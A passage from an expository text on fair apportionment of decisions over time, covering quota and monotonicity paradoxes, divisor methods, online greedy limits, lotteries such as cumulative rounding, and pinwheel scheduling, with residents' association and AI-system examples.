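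Apportionment theorists want corrections to always work this way. A method is *population monotone* if a group that has not shrunk never loses a seat while a group that has not grown gains one. Hamilton's method fails a slightly stricter condition, which compares growth rates. Between 1900 and 1901 Virginia grew by 1.07% and Maine by 0.67%, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

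No method can satisfy both quota and population monotonicity. Balinski and Young first proved a theorem of this kind, and Gölz and colleagues proved a stronger version, with a proof short enough to give in full. The proof uses an example with ten seats and five groups. The table shows each group's size, with its quota in brackets.

| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
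| Original sizes | 824 (8.24) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) | 44 (0.44) |
| Group 5 grows | 824 (6.99) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.37) | 44 (0.37) | 222 (1.88) |
| Groups 2 and 3 shrink | 824 (9.02) | 1 (0.01) | 1 (0.01) | 44 (0.48) | 44 (0.48) |

At the original sizes, quota allows group 1 either nine seats or eight.

Suppose group 1 gets nine of the ten seats and one small group gets the last. The small groups are the same size, so we can call that one group 5. Now let group 5 grow to 222. Under quota, group 1 can now get at most seven seats and group 5 at most two, which leaves at least one seat for groups 2, 3 and 4, which had none. One of them therefore gains a seat while group 1 loses at least two, although neither has changed in size.

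Suppose instead that group 1 gets eight seats and two small groups, 4 and 5, get one each. If the other two shrink to a single member, group 1's quota rises to 9.02. It must then have at least nine seats, which leaves at most one for groups 4 and 5. One of them loses its seat while group 1 gains one, though again neither has changed in size. Both options fail, so no method meets both conditions.

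Earlier proofs, including Balinski and Young's, also assumed that a larger group never gets fewer seats than a smaller one. With a single seat, this means that only the largest group can ever win. The earlier proofs therefore don't cover rules that sometimes let a small group go first, by rotation or by lot. The proof by Gölz and colleagues doesn't make this assumption, so it applies to those rules too.

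Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, has since shown that four groups are enough for the two conditions to conflict. The proof links 13 sets of group sizes so that each rounding choice forces the next, until a yes-or-no choice must equal its opposite. It compares houses of 3, 5, 8 and 10 seats, and the four-group question remains open when the number of seats is fixed. Different house sizes are the relevant case for a running series because the system has usually made more decisions by the time of a recount. With three groups, a method proposed by the American senator Daniel Webster satisfies both conditions, so the residents face no conflict unless a fourth group forms.

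Webster's method is one of the *divisor methods*, which satisfy population monotonicity but not quota. Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, describe them in a form that can run online, where the next decision goes to the group with the largest value of size ÷ *d*(*a*). Here *a* is the group's wins so far and *d* is a fixed increasing function. Webster's method uses *d*(*a*) = *a* + ½, Jefferson's uses *a* + 1, Adams's uses *a*, and Hill's uses √(*a*(*a* + 1)). The US House has used Hill's method since 1941. On the residents' shares, with ties going to A, Webster's method produces the greedy sequence.

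These methods are population monotone. Each group has a list of claims, its size divided by *d*(0), *d*(1), *d*(2) and so on, and it wins once for every claim above a common cut-off. If a group that has not shrunk loses a win, the cut-off must have risen, so a group that has not grown can't have gained one. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024) report in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* that under a few basic conditions, such as treating groups of equal size alike, divisor methods are the only ones with this property.

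These methods can give a group far more or far less than its proportional share. Suppose 51 members of an association of 100 form one group and the other 49 each want something different. Under Webster's method, each of the 49 starts with a claim of 1 ÷ ½ = 2. The large group's claim stays above 2 until it has 25 wins, so it takes the first 25 decisions, when it is due 12.75. Under Jefferson's method, it takes the first 50. Under the methods of Adams and Hill, each of the 49 gets a turn before the large group gets its second, so the group has one win after 50 decisions, when it is due 25.5. It is ordinary for an AI system to serve one large group and many individuals who each want something different, and none of these outcomes looks proportional to the people affected.

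The population paradox does less damage in a running series. Suppose the quota method, using the original sizes in the five-group table, has given nine of the first ten decisions to group 1 and one to a small group. A recount then corrects that small group's size from 44 members to 222, which leaves group 1 two wins above its upper limit. A fresh apportionment of ten seats would have to move one of group 1's seats to a small group whose size had not changed. The running system can't undo its decisions. Instead, it gives decisions 11 and 12 to the group whose count went up, and after decision 12 every group is back within cumulative quota without any unchanged group having gained at group 1's expense.

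Other examples may turn out worse than this one. Varshney notes that the theorem identifies a worst case but not how often it arises or how much harm it does. The paradox also matters more when a system fills the whole list from scratch after each recount, because seats can then move between groups that haven't changed. It can also create bad incentives. Gölz and colleagues worry that where seats depend on a lottery, states might undercount their people at first and reveal the true figure only if it helped them.

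Still, when decisions are taken one at a time, cumulative quota seems a better condition to keep than population monotonicity. Population monotonicity can be violated only when groups are recounted, and later decisions can correct the result. A divisor method can leave a group far from its proportional share even when every headcount is correct.

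## Proportional totals when group shares change

The residents' shares have been the same every week so far, but many decisions affect some groups more than others. Late concerts matter most to the people who live under the stage, and a broken lift matters only to those who use it. Groups also gain and lose members.

A group's due is still the sum of its shares so far, even if its share changes over time. Suppose week 1 is an ordinary programme week. In week 2 the residents decide about late concerts, and C's higher stakes raise its share to 43%. In week 3 they decide about a corridor that only B and C use, so B gets 60% of the influence, C gets 40% and A gets none.

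| Week | Shares of A, B and C | Deficits just before the decision | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.21, 0.43 | −0.14, 0.51, 0.63 | C |
| 3 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | −0.14, 1.11, 0.03 | B |

After three weeks the groups are due 0.86, 1.11 and 1.03 wins, and each has won once, so cumulative quota holds. An amended greedy rule chooses the winners. It picks the group furthest behind, but only from groups with a share above zero in the decision. Without this restriction, A could end up deciding about a corridor it never uses.

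Cembrano and colleagues study the online version of this setting, in which the system learns the shares for each decision only when it has to make that decision. The model also allows several places per decision, as long as each decision meets local quota.

### Four groups are too many

Take four groups of equal size that live on the north, east, south and west sides of a courtyard. The first decision affects all of them, so each has a share of 1/4. Say North wins. The second affects only the other three, with shares of 1/3, and East wins. The third affects only South and West, with shares of 1/2. Whichever of them loses is due

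1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 13/12

wins and has none, although cumulative quota requires at least one.

Choosing different winners would not have helped, because whichever groups win the first two decisions, the third may affect only two groups that have not won yet. If the system gives a decision to a group with no stake in it, even more groups are left without a win.

At the second decision, the system had no information about which groups the third would affect. With the information that these would be South and West, it could have given the second decision to South and the third to West, and every group would have stayed within quota. The total number of decisions alone would not have helped, so a semi-online system has the same problem.

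Cembrano and colleagues prove that an online rule can guarantee cumulative quota for every possible sequence of shares if and only if there are at most three groups. The greedy rule guarantees it for three groups. With *n* groups, the greedy rule keeps each group within (*n* − 1)/2 wins of its proportional total, and no deterministic online rule can guarantee a smaller maximum gap. If all the shares are known in advance, cumulative quota is possible for any number of groups.

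Researchers at IBM had found the same number twenty years earlier. In *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm*, Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005) started from a carpool in which a different set of people rides each day and one of them has to drive. They proved the limit of (*n* − 1)/2 for one winner per decision, and showed that with more than two groups the greedy rule always stays strictly below it. For three groups the limit is 1, so the greedy rule satisfies cumulative quota, which requires staying strictly below 1. In *The Offline Carpool Problem Revisited*, Mneimneh and Farhat (2015) extended the greedy rule's guarantee to several winners per decision by splitting each decision into a series of single-winner decisions.

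### How two-group decisions push groups apart

The proof that no online rule can do better uses a kind of decision that Cembrano and colleagues call a *splitter*. It affects only two groups, whose deficits *x* and *y* are less than 1 apart. Let *x* be the larger and *g* = *x* − *y* the gap. The group further behind gets a share of (1 − *g*)/2 and the other gets (1 + *g*)/2. Adding these shares brings both deficits to (*x* + *y* + 1)/2. One group then wins, and its deficit drops by 1. Whichever group wins, the two deficits end up exactly 1 apart, with the same average as before the decision.

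Suppose the deficits are 1 and 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, and both deficits rise to 1.25. Whichever group the rule selects falls to 0.25, and the other stays at 1.25, which is higher than either deficit was before the decision.

Here is what ten splitters do to four groups that start level.

| Decision | Deficits of the two groups affected | Their shares | All four deficits afterwards |
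|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 |
| 6 | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.25, 0.25, −0.5, −1 |
| 7 | −0.5, −1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.25, 0.25, −0.25, −1.25 |
| 8 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.25, 0.5, −0.5, −1.25 |
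| 9 | 1.25, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.875 | 1.375, 0.375, −0.5, −1.25 |
| 10 | −0.5, −1.25 | 0.125, 0.875 | 1.375, 0.375, −0.375, −1.375 |

The largest deficit rises from 1 to 1.25 to 1.375, and further rounds take it to 1.4375 and so on, halving the distance to 1.5 each time. The four deficits approach 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are one win apart. With *n* groups, the largest deficit in this pattern approaches (*n* − 1)/2. For three groups that limit is 1, and seven splitters are enough to put some group 127/128 of a win away from its due, so the residents' guarantee holds only narrowly.

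Coppersmith and colleagues argue that the ladder always forms. They track the sum of the squared deficits. A splitter on two groups with a gap of *g* raises this sum by (1 − *g*²)/2, which is positive whenever the gap is below 1. If splitters are always applied to the two groups that are closest together, either the smallest gap gets arbitrarily close to 1 or it stays clearly below 1. In the first case, the top and bottom groups end up nearly *n* − 1 apart, so one of them is nearly (*n* − 1)/2 from its due. In the second, the sum of squares grows without limit, and so do the deficits.

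The greedy rule prevents the second possibility. Under it, any *k* groups together are never more than *k*(*n* − *k*)/2 wins behind or ahead, which is exactly the total for the top *k* rungs of the ladder. Setting *k* = 1 gives the limit for a single group. Larger values of *k* matter to groups with a common cause. For example, 25 out of 50 groups could together be about 312 wins short.

Equal shares can lead to deviations nearly as large as those from stakes as unusual as 0.125 and 0.875. In the original carpool problem, everyone affected by a decision has the same share of it. Coppersmith and colleagues show that, with *n* groups, every online rule can leave some group more than 3(*n* − 1)/8 − 1/4 wins from its proportional total. For 50 groups that is about 18 wins, and the proof uses only decisions that affect two or three groups at a time.

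The better objection is that each splitter has to bring together two particular groups according to their current deficits, which an ordinary run of business is unlikely to do for long. Someone who controls the agenda could do it on purpose, though. If they know the rule and it is deterministic, they can work out what it will do and set the whole agenda in advance.

### When groups without a stake may win

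The limit is much smaller if the system may give a decision to any group, even one without a stake. Computer scientists met this version of the problem when dividing a processor's time among jobs. Adler, Berenbrink and colleagues (2003) model each job as a leaking bucket in *A Proportionate Fair Scheduling Rule with Good Worst-case Performance*. In each time step, the buckets leak one unit of water in total, each in proportion to its job's share, and the scheduler pours one unit into the emptiest bucket. A job's deficit is how far the water in its bucket has fallen below the starting level.

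They prove that after each refill no deficit exceeds *H*(*n*) − 1, where

*H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

This holds even if the leaks change from step to step. No scheduler can guarantee a smaller limit when it can't predict those changes. For four groups, the limit is 13/12, the same as the deficit in the courtyard example.

| Number of groups | Online, only groups with a stake may win | Online, any group may win | All shares known in advance |
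|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | below 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.9 | below 1 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 3.5 | below 1 |

The greedy rule keeps every group less than a full win ahead when any group may win, because it can always pick the group that is furthest behind. If only groups with a stake in a decision may win it, the group furthest behind can be ineligible for one decision after another. The rule can also be left with only groups that are already ahead, as in decisions 4, 7 and 10 of the ten splitters, where both affected groups had a surplus.

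The larger limit is the relevant one for decisions like those about the corridor that B and C use. A system can achieve the smaller limit only by sometimes letting A decide about that corridor. A's running total would then go up without its members gaining anything, and B and C would lose their say over their own corridor.

If every group has some share in every decision, however small, one compromise is to let the greedy rule pick any group, in which case the smaller limit applies. This seems reasonable for the weekly programme, since anyone can attend, but a group with a 1% share will occasionally decide a question that hardly affects it.

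Fixed shares are a special case of this, because every group then always has a stake. So with 50 groups and fixed shares, the greedy rule never leaves a group more than 3.5 wins short. The limit proved by Harrenstein and colleagues allowed a group to fall 24 wins below its due rounded down. Adler and colleagues found fixed shares that bring the greedy rule's shortfall arbitrarily close to *H*(*n*) − 1, but their construction needs some groups to be enormously larger than others.

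### What the limit means for a small group

These limits do not depend on how many decisions the system has made. After *T* decisions, a group's fraction of the wins differs from its average share by at most (*n* − 1)/(2*T*). For 50 groups, this bound is 2.45 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and about a quarter of a point after 10,000, and it approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

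A small group may have to wait a long time before a limit guarantees it any wins. A group with an average share of 2% is due 20 wins after 1,000 decisions, but a limit of 24.5 allows it to have none. The limit doesn't guarantee it a first win until it is due more than 24.5, which takes just over 1,225 decisions. That is more than 23 years for an association that makes one decision a week, but less than two weeks for an AI system that makes a hundred a day. The system's users might therefore reasonably accept a limit that no residents' association should.

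### What a system gains from knowing future shares

The last column of the table is based on a theorem by Robert Tijdeman, whose rule for choosing the chairman of a union of states appeared earlier as an online rule for fixed shares. He proved that for *any* sequence of shares, fixed or changing, some sequence of winners keeps every deficit and surplus within *L* = 1 − 1/(2*n* − 2). The difference is what the system has to know.

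Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, state a version of the rule using deadlines. A group is a candidate for a decision if its deficit, including its current share, is at least 1/(2*n* − 2). Its deadline is the decision at which its deficit would reach *L* if it won nothing more. The system picks the candidate with the earliest deadline.

A system can find the deadline by dividing the distance to *L* by the group's share if that share is fixed, but if shares change, it has to add up the group's actual future shares until they reach *L*. It therefore needs the shares far enough ahead to determine which candidate's deadline falls first. A calendar that lists which groups each coming decision affects, and how much, would be enough, without any forecast of what people will want.

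In the courtyard example, the rule keeps every group's total within *L* but gives the third decision to the wrong group. With four groups, *L* is 5/6. Only South and West are due to reach it, both at the third decision, so the rule gives the first decision to South and the second to West. By the third, only North and East are candidates, so one of them decides a question that affects only South and West.

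Mneimneh and Farhat published a counterexample of this kind to correct a claim that Tijdeman's rule solves the carpool problem. Tijdeman had already settled the case of one winner per decision, but they thought the problem was still open when all the shares are known. They proved a weaker result, in which the final totals are correct but earlier deficits can grow with the square of the number of groups. Liu and Reis point out that Tijdeman's first solution, from 1973, never gives a decision to a group with a zero share and still keeps every deficit and surplus strictly below 1. They also show that no method that excludes zero-share groups in this way can guarantee a smaller limit, even for three groups.

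Cembrano and colleagues have a short proof that also covers decisions with several places to fill. It treats each place as a unit of flow that goes to a group with a stake in the decision, and then through that group's running total. After every decision, the running total must lie between the group's due rounded down and its due rounded up. If places could be divided, giving each group exactly its share would satisfy all these limits. Because the limits are whole numbers, a standard theorem about network flows guarantees that a whole-number solution exists whenever a fractional one does. That solution is a list of winners that satisfies cumulative quota after every decision.

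How much of this an AI system can use depends on whether it knows the groups' future shares. A system that plans a season of events from a published calendar does. An assistant that answers whatever people ask next does not, and if members leave because of its earlier choices, no calendar could be accurate. Some systems are in between. Baruah, Gehrke and colleagues, in *Fair on-line scheduling of a dynamic set of tasks*, draw on Tijdeman's work to schedule computing tasks that can arrive and depart at any time but each need a specific fraction of a resource over an extended period. Residents' groups whose sizes change only at the annual membership renewal would be in a similar position for most of the year.

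Decisions also differ in importance, so counting a new roof and a film night as one win each would measure influence poorly. Liu and Reis prove that if each decision has a weight, and the shares and weights are known in advance, a system can keep every group within *L* times the heaviest weight of its proportional total. If the roof counts as ten film nights, a group may therefore be almost ten film nights short. Their rule can pick groups that have no stake in the decision. As of late 2025, it was still an open question whether a system can always keep every group within the heaviest weight when only groups with a stake may win.

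Even complete knowledge of the future doesn't make every stretch of decisions proportional. Cumulative quota counts wins from the first decision, so a group can stay within quota while going from almost one win ahead to almost one win behind, which leaves it nearly two wins short over that stretch. Liu and Reis give an example with three groups whose fixed shares are 1%, 48% and 51%. They checked by computer that every arrangement of 100 decisions contains a stretch in which some group's wins differ from its due by at least 1.32. A resident who moves in partway through and counts from that day may therefore find her group more than one win short, even though its total since the first decision is within quota.

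## Lotteries that keep to a running total

Under the greedy rule, anyone who knows the shares and the past winners can work out who wins next. With fixed shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for A, B and C, A always wins week 1. If the programme ends after week 1, C had no chance of winning, whereas a lottery would have given it a 20% chance.

*Ex ante proportionality* requires such a chance, equal to the group's share, in every decision.

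### Is a chance a form of influence?

One reason to think so is that in a weekly lottery among the residents' groups, each of the 100 members adds one percentage point to the chance of the item he or she wants. Under majority rule, a member of C could stay at home every week without changing any result. Gölz and colleagues also calculate that under a lottery, New York's 89 missing residents would have changed the state's expected number of seats by only 0.0001.

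Exact chances also protect a group when some decisions matter more than others. If C has a 20% chance of winning every decision, it has a 20% chance of deciding about the new roof. As long as the weight of each decision does not depend on the draws, C's expected share of the total weight is exactly 20%. A rule that only counts wins could let C decide only about film nights. A chair who knows that the greedy rule will give week 3 to C can put something trivial on that week's agenda, but cannot do this if the winner is drawn after the agenda is set.

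However, a group that loses the draw gains nothing from having had a chance. If C loses, its members watch the same film that majority rule would have given them. An expectation of 0.2 wins is an average over many draws, and the association may hold only one. The result of a draw also doesn't depend on reasons. If C wins, 80 people get an item they did not want because of a random number, not because anyone in C persuaded them. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners and the public have often resisted lotteries. They see signs of change in citizens' assemblies, which are panels of randomly chosen citizens that present their random selection as a source of legitimacy.

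A chance of winning seems to be a form of influence, but it is worth much less to a group that never wins. Over a long series of decisions, a system should therefore try to give every group its exact chance each time and keep each group's total wins close to the number those chances predict.

### What independent draws leave to luck

A separate draw each week gives each group its exact chance of winning but does not control the totals. C can expect 20 wins in 100 weeks, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. It will have between 12 and 28 wins about 97% of the time. There is a 1.2% chance (0.8^20) that it wins none of the first 20 weeks.

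The typical error grows with the square root of the number of decisions. After 10,000 decisions the standard deviation is 40 wins, which is 0.4% of all decisions, down from 4% after 100. Cumulative quota would keep the error below one win throughout.

When there are many groups, some are almost certain to be unlucky. With 50 groups that each have a 2% share, each group has a 13% chance of winning none of the first 100 decisions. On average, six or seven groups will have won none by then, although each is due two.

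### One random number for two groups

In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a lottery for parliamentary seats that needs very little randomness. It puts the groups in a random order and lays their quotas end to end along a line, starting at a random point between 0 and 1. Each group gets one seat for every whole number in its stretch of the line.

In the programme with four places a week, A, B and C have quotas of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. If the random order is A, B, C and the line starts at 0.3, A's stretch runs to 2.3 and contains the whole numbers 1 and 2. B's runs to 3.5 and contains 3, and C's runs to 4.3 and contains 4. If the line starts above 0.8 instead, B's stretch contains both 3 and 4, and C gets no place. C therefore misses out 20% of the time, as its quota of 0.8 requires.

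Many other lotteries also give exact chances within quota, but they differ in how the groups' outcomes are correlated, which matters to groups with a common cause. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* adds the condition that when a set of parties gains votes, those parties should become more likely to gain seats jointly, and proves that Sampford's sampling scheme satisfies a version of this condition.

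Cembrano and colleagues point out that the same idea works over time when there are only two groups. The system draws one random offset between 0 and 1 and adds the first group's share to it at each decision. The first group wins whenever the sum reaches or passes a whole number, and the other group wins the rest. Suppose A and B merge into one group with a share of 0.8, C has the remaining 0.2, and the offset is 0.35. C's sums are 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.15, so it wins decision 4 and every fifth decision after that.

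Each decision adds a stretch as long as the group's share, and because the starting point is random, the chance that a whole number falls in that stretch equals the share. If the group's shares so far add up to *V* and the offset is *λ*, the group has won *V* + *λ* times, rounded down, which is always *V* rounded down or up. The other group's total is therefore within its own quota too. The shares can change over time, and the system doesn't need to know future ones, because it uses only the sum so far.

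The drawback is that anyone who learns the offset can predict every later win for as long as the shares are predictable. C had a 20% chance of winning week 5 before the offset was drawn, but once it has won week 4, everyone can work out that it will lose weeks 5 to 8, even if nobody leaks the offset. The chair can then schedule the roof for week 5.

Any lottery that keeps cumulative quota has this weakness to some degree. For example, if C loses the first four weeks, it must win the fifth. A system can reduce the problem by drawing a new offset every five weeks, when C's due is a whole number. Both guarantees still hold, but C might then win week 1 and not win again until week 10.

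Separate offsets do not work for three groups. A, with half the influence, would win every second week, and C would win every fifth. C's weeks would alternate between odd and even numbers, so one week in every ten would belong to both A and C, whatever their offsets.

### A lottery over whole sequences

The three groups can still have both guarantees if the system draws a complete sequence of winners instead of one winner at a time. In the residents' lottery, the system picks a number from 1 to 10 at random and follows that row for ten weeks.

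| Draw | Winners of weeks 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | C A B A B A C A B A |
| 2 | A C B A A B A C A B |
| 3 | C A A B B A A B C A |
| 4 | B A A C A B C A B A |
| 5 | A B C A B A A B A C |
| 6 | B A C A A B B A C A |
| 7 | B A A B C A A C A B |
| 8 | A B A B C A A B A C |
| 9 | A C B A A C B A B A |
| 10 | A B A C A C B A A B |

In any given week, A wins in five of the rows, B in three and C in two, so the chances are exact. Every row also satisfies cumulative quota after every week, so C always has its first win by week 5 and its second by week 10. After ten weeks everyone has had exactly their share, so the association can draw again.

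Such a lottery is hard to build one decision at a time, because early results that keep every group within quota can make it impossible to stay within quota later. Gölz and colleagues give an example with four groups of sizes 1, 2, 1 and 2. If the two small groups win the first two decisions, every group is still within quota. But after the third decision, each large group is due exactly one win. Neither has won yet, and only one can win the third decision. Gölz and colleagues call such a position "toxic".

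A lottery that avoids toxic positions can still fail if its early chances are wrong. Suppose four groups have 45, 25, 15 and 15 members, and there is a 25% chance that after three decisions every group except the second has one win. The second group is due exactly one win after four decisions, so it must then win the fourth, which leaves the largest group with one. Under quota, the largest group can have at most two wins in any other case. Its average is therefore at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, but it is due 1.8.

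### How cumulative rounding works

Gölz and colleagues solve both problems with a method they call *cumulative rounding*, which rounds the whole series together. It builds on *dependent rounding*, which Gandhi, Khuller, Parthasarathy and Srinivasan published in 2006.

Dependent rounding starts from a graph, a set of points joined by edges, in which each edge has a weight between 0 and 1. For a single decision, one point represents the decision, and an edge joins it to a point for each group. Each edge's weight is that group's share, here 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2. The procedure randomly moves weight between edges until every weight is 0 or 1, and the group whose edge has weight 1 wins.

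For example, it might begin with A, which has 0.5, and B, which has 0.3. Either B's 0.3 moves to A, which leaves A with 0.8 and B with nothing, or A's 0.5 moves to B, which leaves B with 0.8 and A with nothing. The first move must have probability 5/8 and the second 3/8 to keep the averages unchanged. If A has the 0.8, a second random step picks A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. A's overall chance is 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as at the start, and the same arithmetic gives B 0.3 and C 0.2.

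In larger graphs, the procedure alternately raises and lowers the weights along a path or a closed loop. The number of edges that remain at each point always equals the sum of the original weights there, rounded down or up. Cumulative rounding uses this property to enforce the running totals.

It first makes one copy of the small graph for each decision. On their own, these copies would amount to independent lotteries. The method then adds edges that link each group's results over time. For every group and decision, they represent three possible facts:

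- The group wins this decision.
- Before the decision, its total was its due rounded up.
- After the decision, its total is its due rounded down.

If the group's due does not reach a new whole number in this decision, cumulative quota means that exactly one of these facts holds. If it does reach one, exactly two hold. (A total that equals a whole-number due counts as rounded down.) Each fact has an edge whose weight is its probability. These are the weights for C in the first five weeks:

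| Week | C wins this week | C was rounded up before | C is rounded down after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 |

The three edges in each row meet at one point. Because their weights add up to a whole number, dependent rounding must keep exactly that many edges. Another point connects each week to the next, so the procedure keeps exactly one of "rounded down after week 2" and "rounded up before week 3". When it raises C's weight in one week, it can therefore lower C's weight in a nearby week and adjust the other groups to match. Once no fractional weights remain, the remaining edges give a complete list of winners.

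This gives every group its exact chance in each decision and also satisfies cumulative quota, for any number of groups. The shares may change from one decision to the next, but the system has to know them all before it starts. Gölz and colleagues prove that the computing time grows no faster than the square of the number of decisions, which is manageable for a season of weekly events. If the shares are fixed, the series can also run forever. They prove that the constraints reset whenever every group is due a whole number of wins, so the residents need to plan only ten weeks at a time.

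In *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*, Cembrano and colleagues describe the same lotteries more simply for fixed shares. They use the same kind of network flow that proves that cumulative quota is possible when all shares are known. The exactly proportional flow is a weighted average of whole-number flows, so a system can use the weights as probabilities and draw one list of winners. The residents' lottery is an average of this kind, with equal weight on each of its ten rows.

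### The European Commission

The European Commission, which acts much like a government for the European Union, has one commissioner from each of the 27 member states. The largest states typically get the important portfolios. In 2009, Buchstein and Hein proposed cutting the Commission to 15 members and choosing the states by lottery every five years, with weights that give small states a better chance than their population alone would. They expected the seats to even out over politically relevant periods.

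A later simulation by Buchstein, Hein and Jünger undermined that expectation. Gölz and colleagues report that the probability that every state had sent a commissioner reached 99% only after 30 lotteries, or 150 years.

Cumulative rounding would guarantee that even the smallest states serve at least once within 55 years, or 11 lotteries. In the simulation, these states each had a chance of about 0.187 per lottery, so the number of times such a state is due to serve rises by 11 × 0.187 ≈ 2.06 over any 11 consecutive lotteries. Rounding up at the start and down at the end can reduce that rise by less than 2, so the state must serve at least once. With independent lotteries, it would have about a 10% chance of missing all 11.

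The 55-year guarantee applies to any stretch of the series, including one that starts just after a state has served. After the first six lotteries, the smallest state is due 1.12 terms, so every state must have served within 30 years of the first lottery. This 30-year figure is fairer to compare with the 150 years in the simulation, though a small country might reasonably find even 30 years too long.

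The largest states pose a separate problem for the proposal. Their weights entitle each of them to more than one of the 15 seats, but a state may hold only one, so no lottery can give every state its exact share. Gölz and colleagues suggest enlarging the Commission, letting a state send several commissioners, or changing the weights.

### When the shares arrive one at a time

Cumulative rounding does not help a system that learns each decision's shares only when it has to decide. For two groups, the single random offset still works. With three, the right probabilities for one decision depend on the outcomes of earlier ones. Cembrano and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the shares of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in week 1, and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in week 2.

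After two weeks B is due 1.1 wins, so it must have at least one. If B did not win week 1, it must win week 2, and C has no chance that week. C's entire 20% chance of winning week 2 must therefore come from the case in which B won week 1.

| Winner of week 1 | Probability | Possible winners of week 2 | C's chance in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | B | 0 |
| B | 30% | B or C | 2/3 |
| C | 10% | B | 0 |

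C's overall chance is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, as required. If the system drew week 2 by the shares alone, it would break cumulative quota whenever C won week 2 and B had not won week 1, which would happen 14% of the time. If it gave B the win whenever B needed it to meet quota and used the shares otherwise, C's overall chance would fall to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The correct figure of 2/3 depends on B's 30% chance of winning week 1. The system must therefore keep track of how likely the other possible histories were, as well as who won in the past.

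Cembrano and colleagues turn this calculation into a general method. Before each decision, the system lists the possible sets of groups whose totals are rounded up, along with each set's probability. It then assigns each set's probability to possible next winners so that cumulative quota holds in every case and each group's overall chance equals its share. They prove that this is always possible with up to three groups, and that every online rule with both guarantees works this way.

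With two groups, a rule can ensure that losing one decision never reduces a group's chance in another, but this is not always possible with three. Suppose the first decision affects A and B equally, the second has shares of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and the third has shares of 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C. If B loses the first decision, it must win the second, because it is then due 1.1 wins. That leaves C with no wins when it is due 1.2 after the third decision, so C must win the third. Losing the first decision therefore reduces B's chance in the third from 20% to zero, although B wins the second as compensation.

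For four or more groups, no online method can guarantee both exact chances and cumulative quota, because none can guarantee quota alone when the shares keep changing. Random draws help if the person who sets the agenda must fix it before the draws, but quota can still fail. In the courtyard example, one of the four groups must have at least a 1/4 chance of winning the first decision. If it wins, one of the other three must have at least a 1/3 chance of winning the second. Someone who knows these chances can build the agenda around those two winners and let the third decision affect only the remaining two groups. Cumulative quota then fails with a probability of at least 1/12. With 40 groups split into ten separate sets of four, that probability rises to at least 58%.

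Cembrano and colleagues left open in late 2025 whether a lottery for four or more groups can combine exact chances with the best deterministic limit of (*n* − 1)/2 wins. Without one, a system with many groups and unpredictable shares has to choose between the greedy rule and independent draws. For 50 groups with an average share of 2%, independent draws are not obviously worse, because the standard deviation of a group's total stays below the greedy rule's limit of 24.5 wins for about 30,000 decisions. But the greedy rule comes near its limit only on a very unusual agenda, whereas independent draws produce errors with no fixed limit on any agenda.

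## Limits on how long a group can go without a win

A resident deciding whether to stay in the association may care less about how many decisions her group wins overall than about how long she has to wait for something she wants. A system could guarantee her group a proportional share of wins by the end of the series, a proportional share at every moment, or at least one win in every stretch of a fixed length. These guarantees are easy to confuse. Suppose a group of 80 and a group of 20 share 100 decisions.

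| Sequence | Wins for the small group | Largest deficit of either group | Small group's longest run without a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group wins 80, then small group wins 20 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| The groups alternate | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Small group wins every fifth decision | 20 | 0.8 | 4 |

The 80–20 sequence ends with exactly proportional totals, but the small group has no wins for most of the series. Alternating keeps everyone's waits short but gives the small group two and a half times its share. Only the last sequence does well on every measure.

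When shares are fixed, cumulative quota also limits how long a group can go without a win. A group with a share of *s* always loses fewer than 2/*s* decisions in a row, because the most it can fall is from just under one win ahead to just under one win behind. The group of 20 could win decision 1 and then lose eight in a row, but it must win decision 10. This protection weakens when shares change unpredictably. With 50 groups, the best limit for an online rule is 24.5 wins ahead or behind. Within that limit, a group with an average share of 2% could lose almost 2,450 decisions in a row.

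### Promises that fit together

Suppose the system promises each group one win in every *a* consecutive decisions, with a different *a* for each group. Computer scientists call the task of keeping all these promises *pinwheel scheduling*. The system can't keep them all if the fractions 1/*a* add up to more than 1, since each decision has only one winner, and it may be unable to even if they add up to exactly 1.

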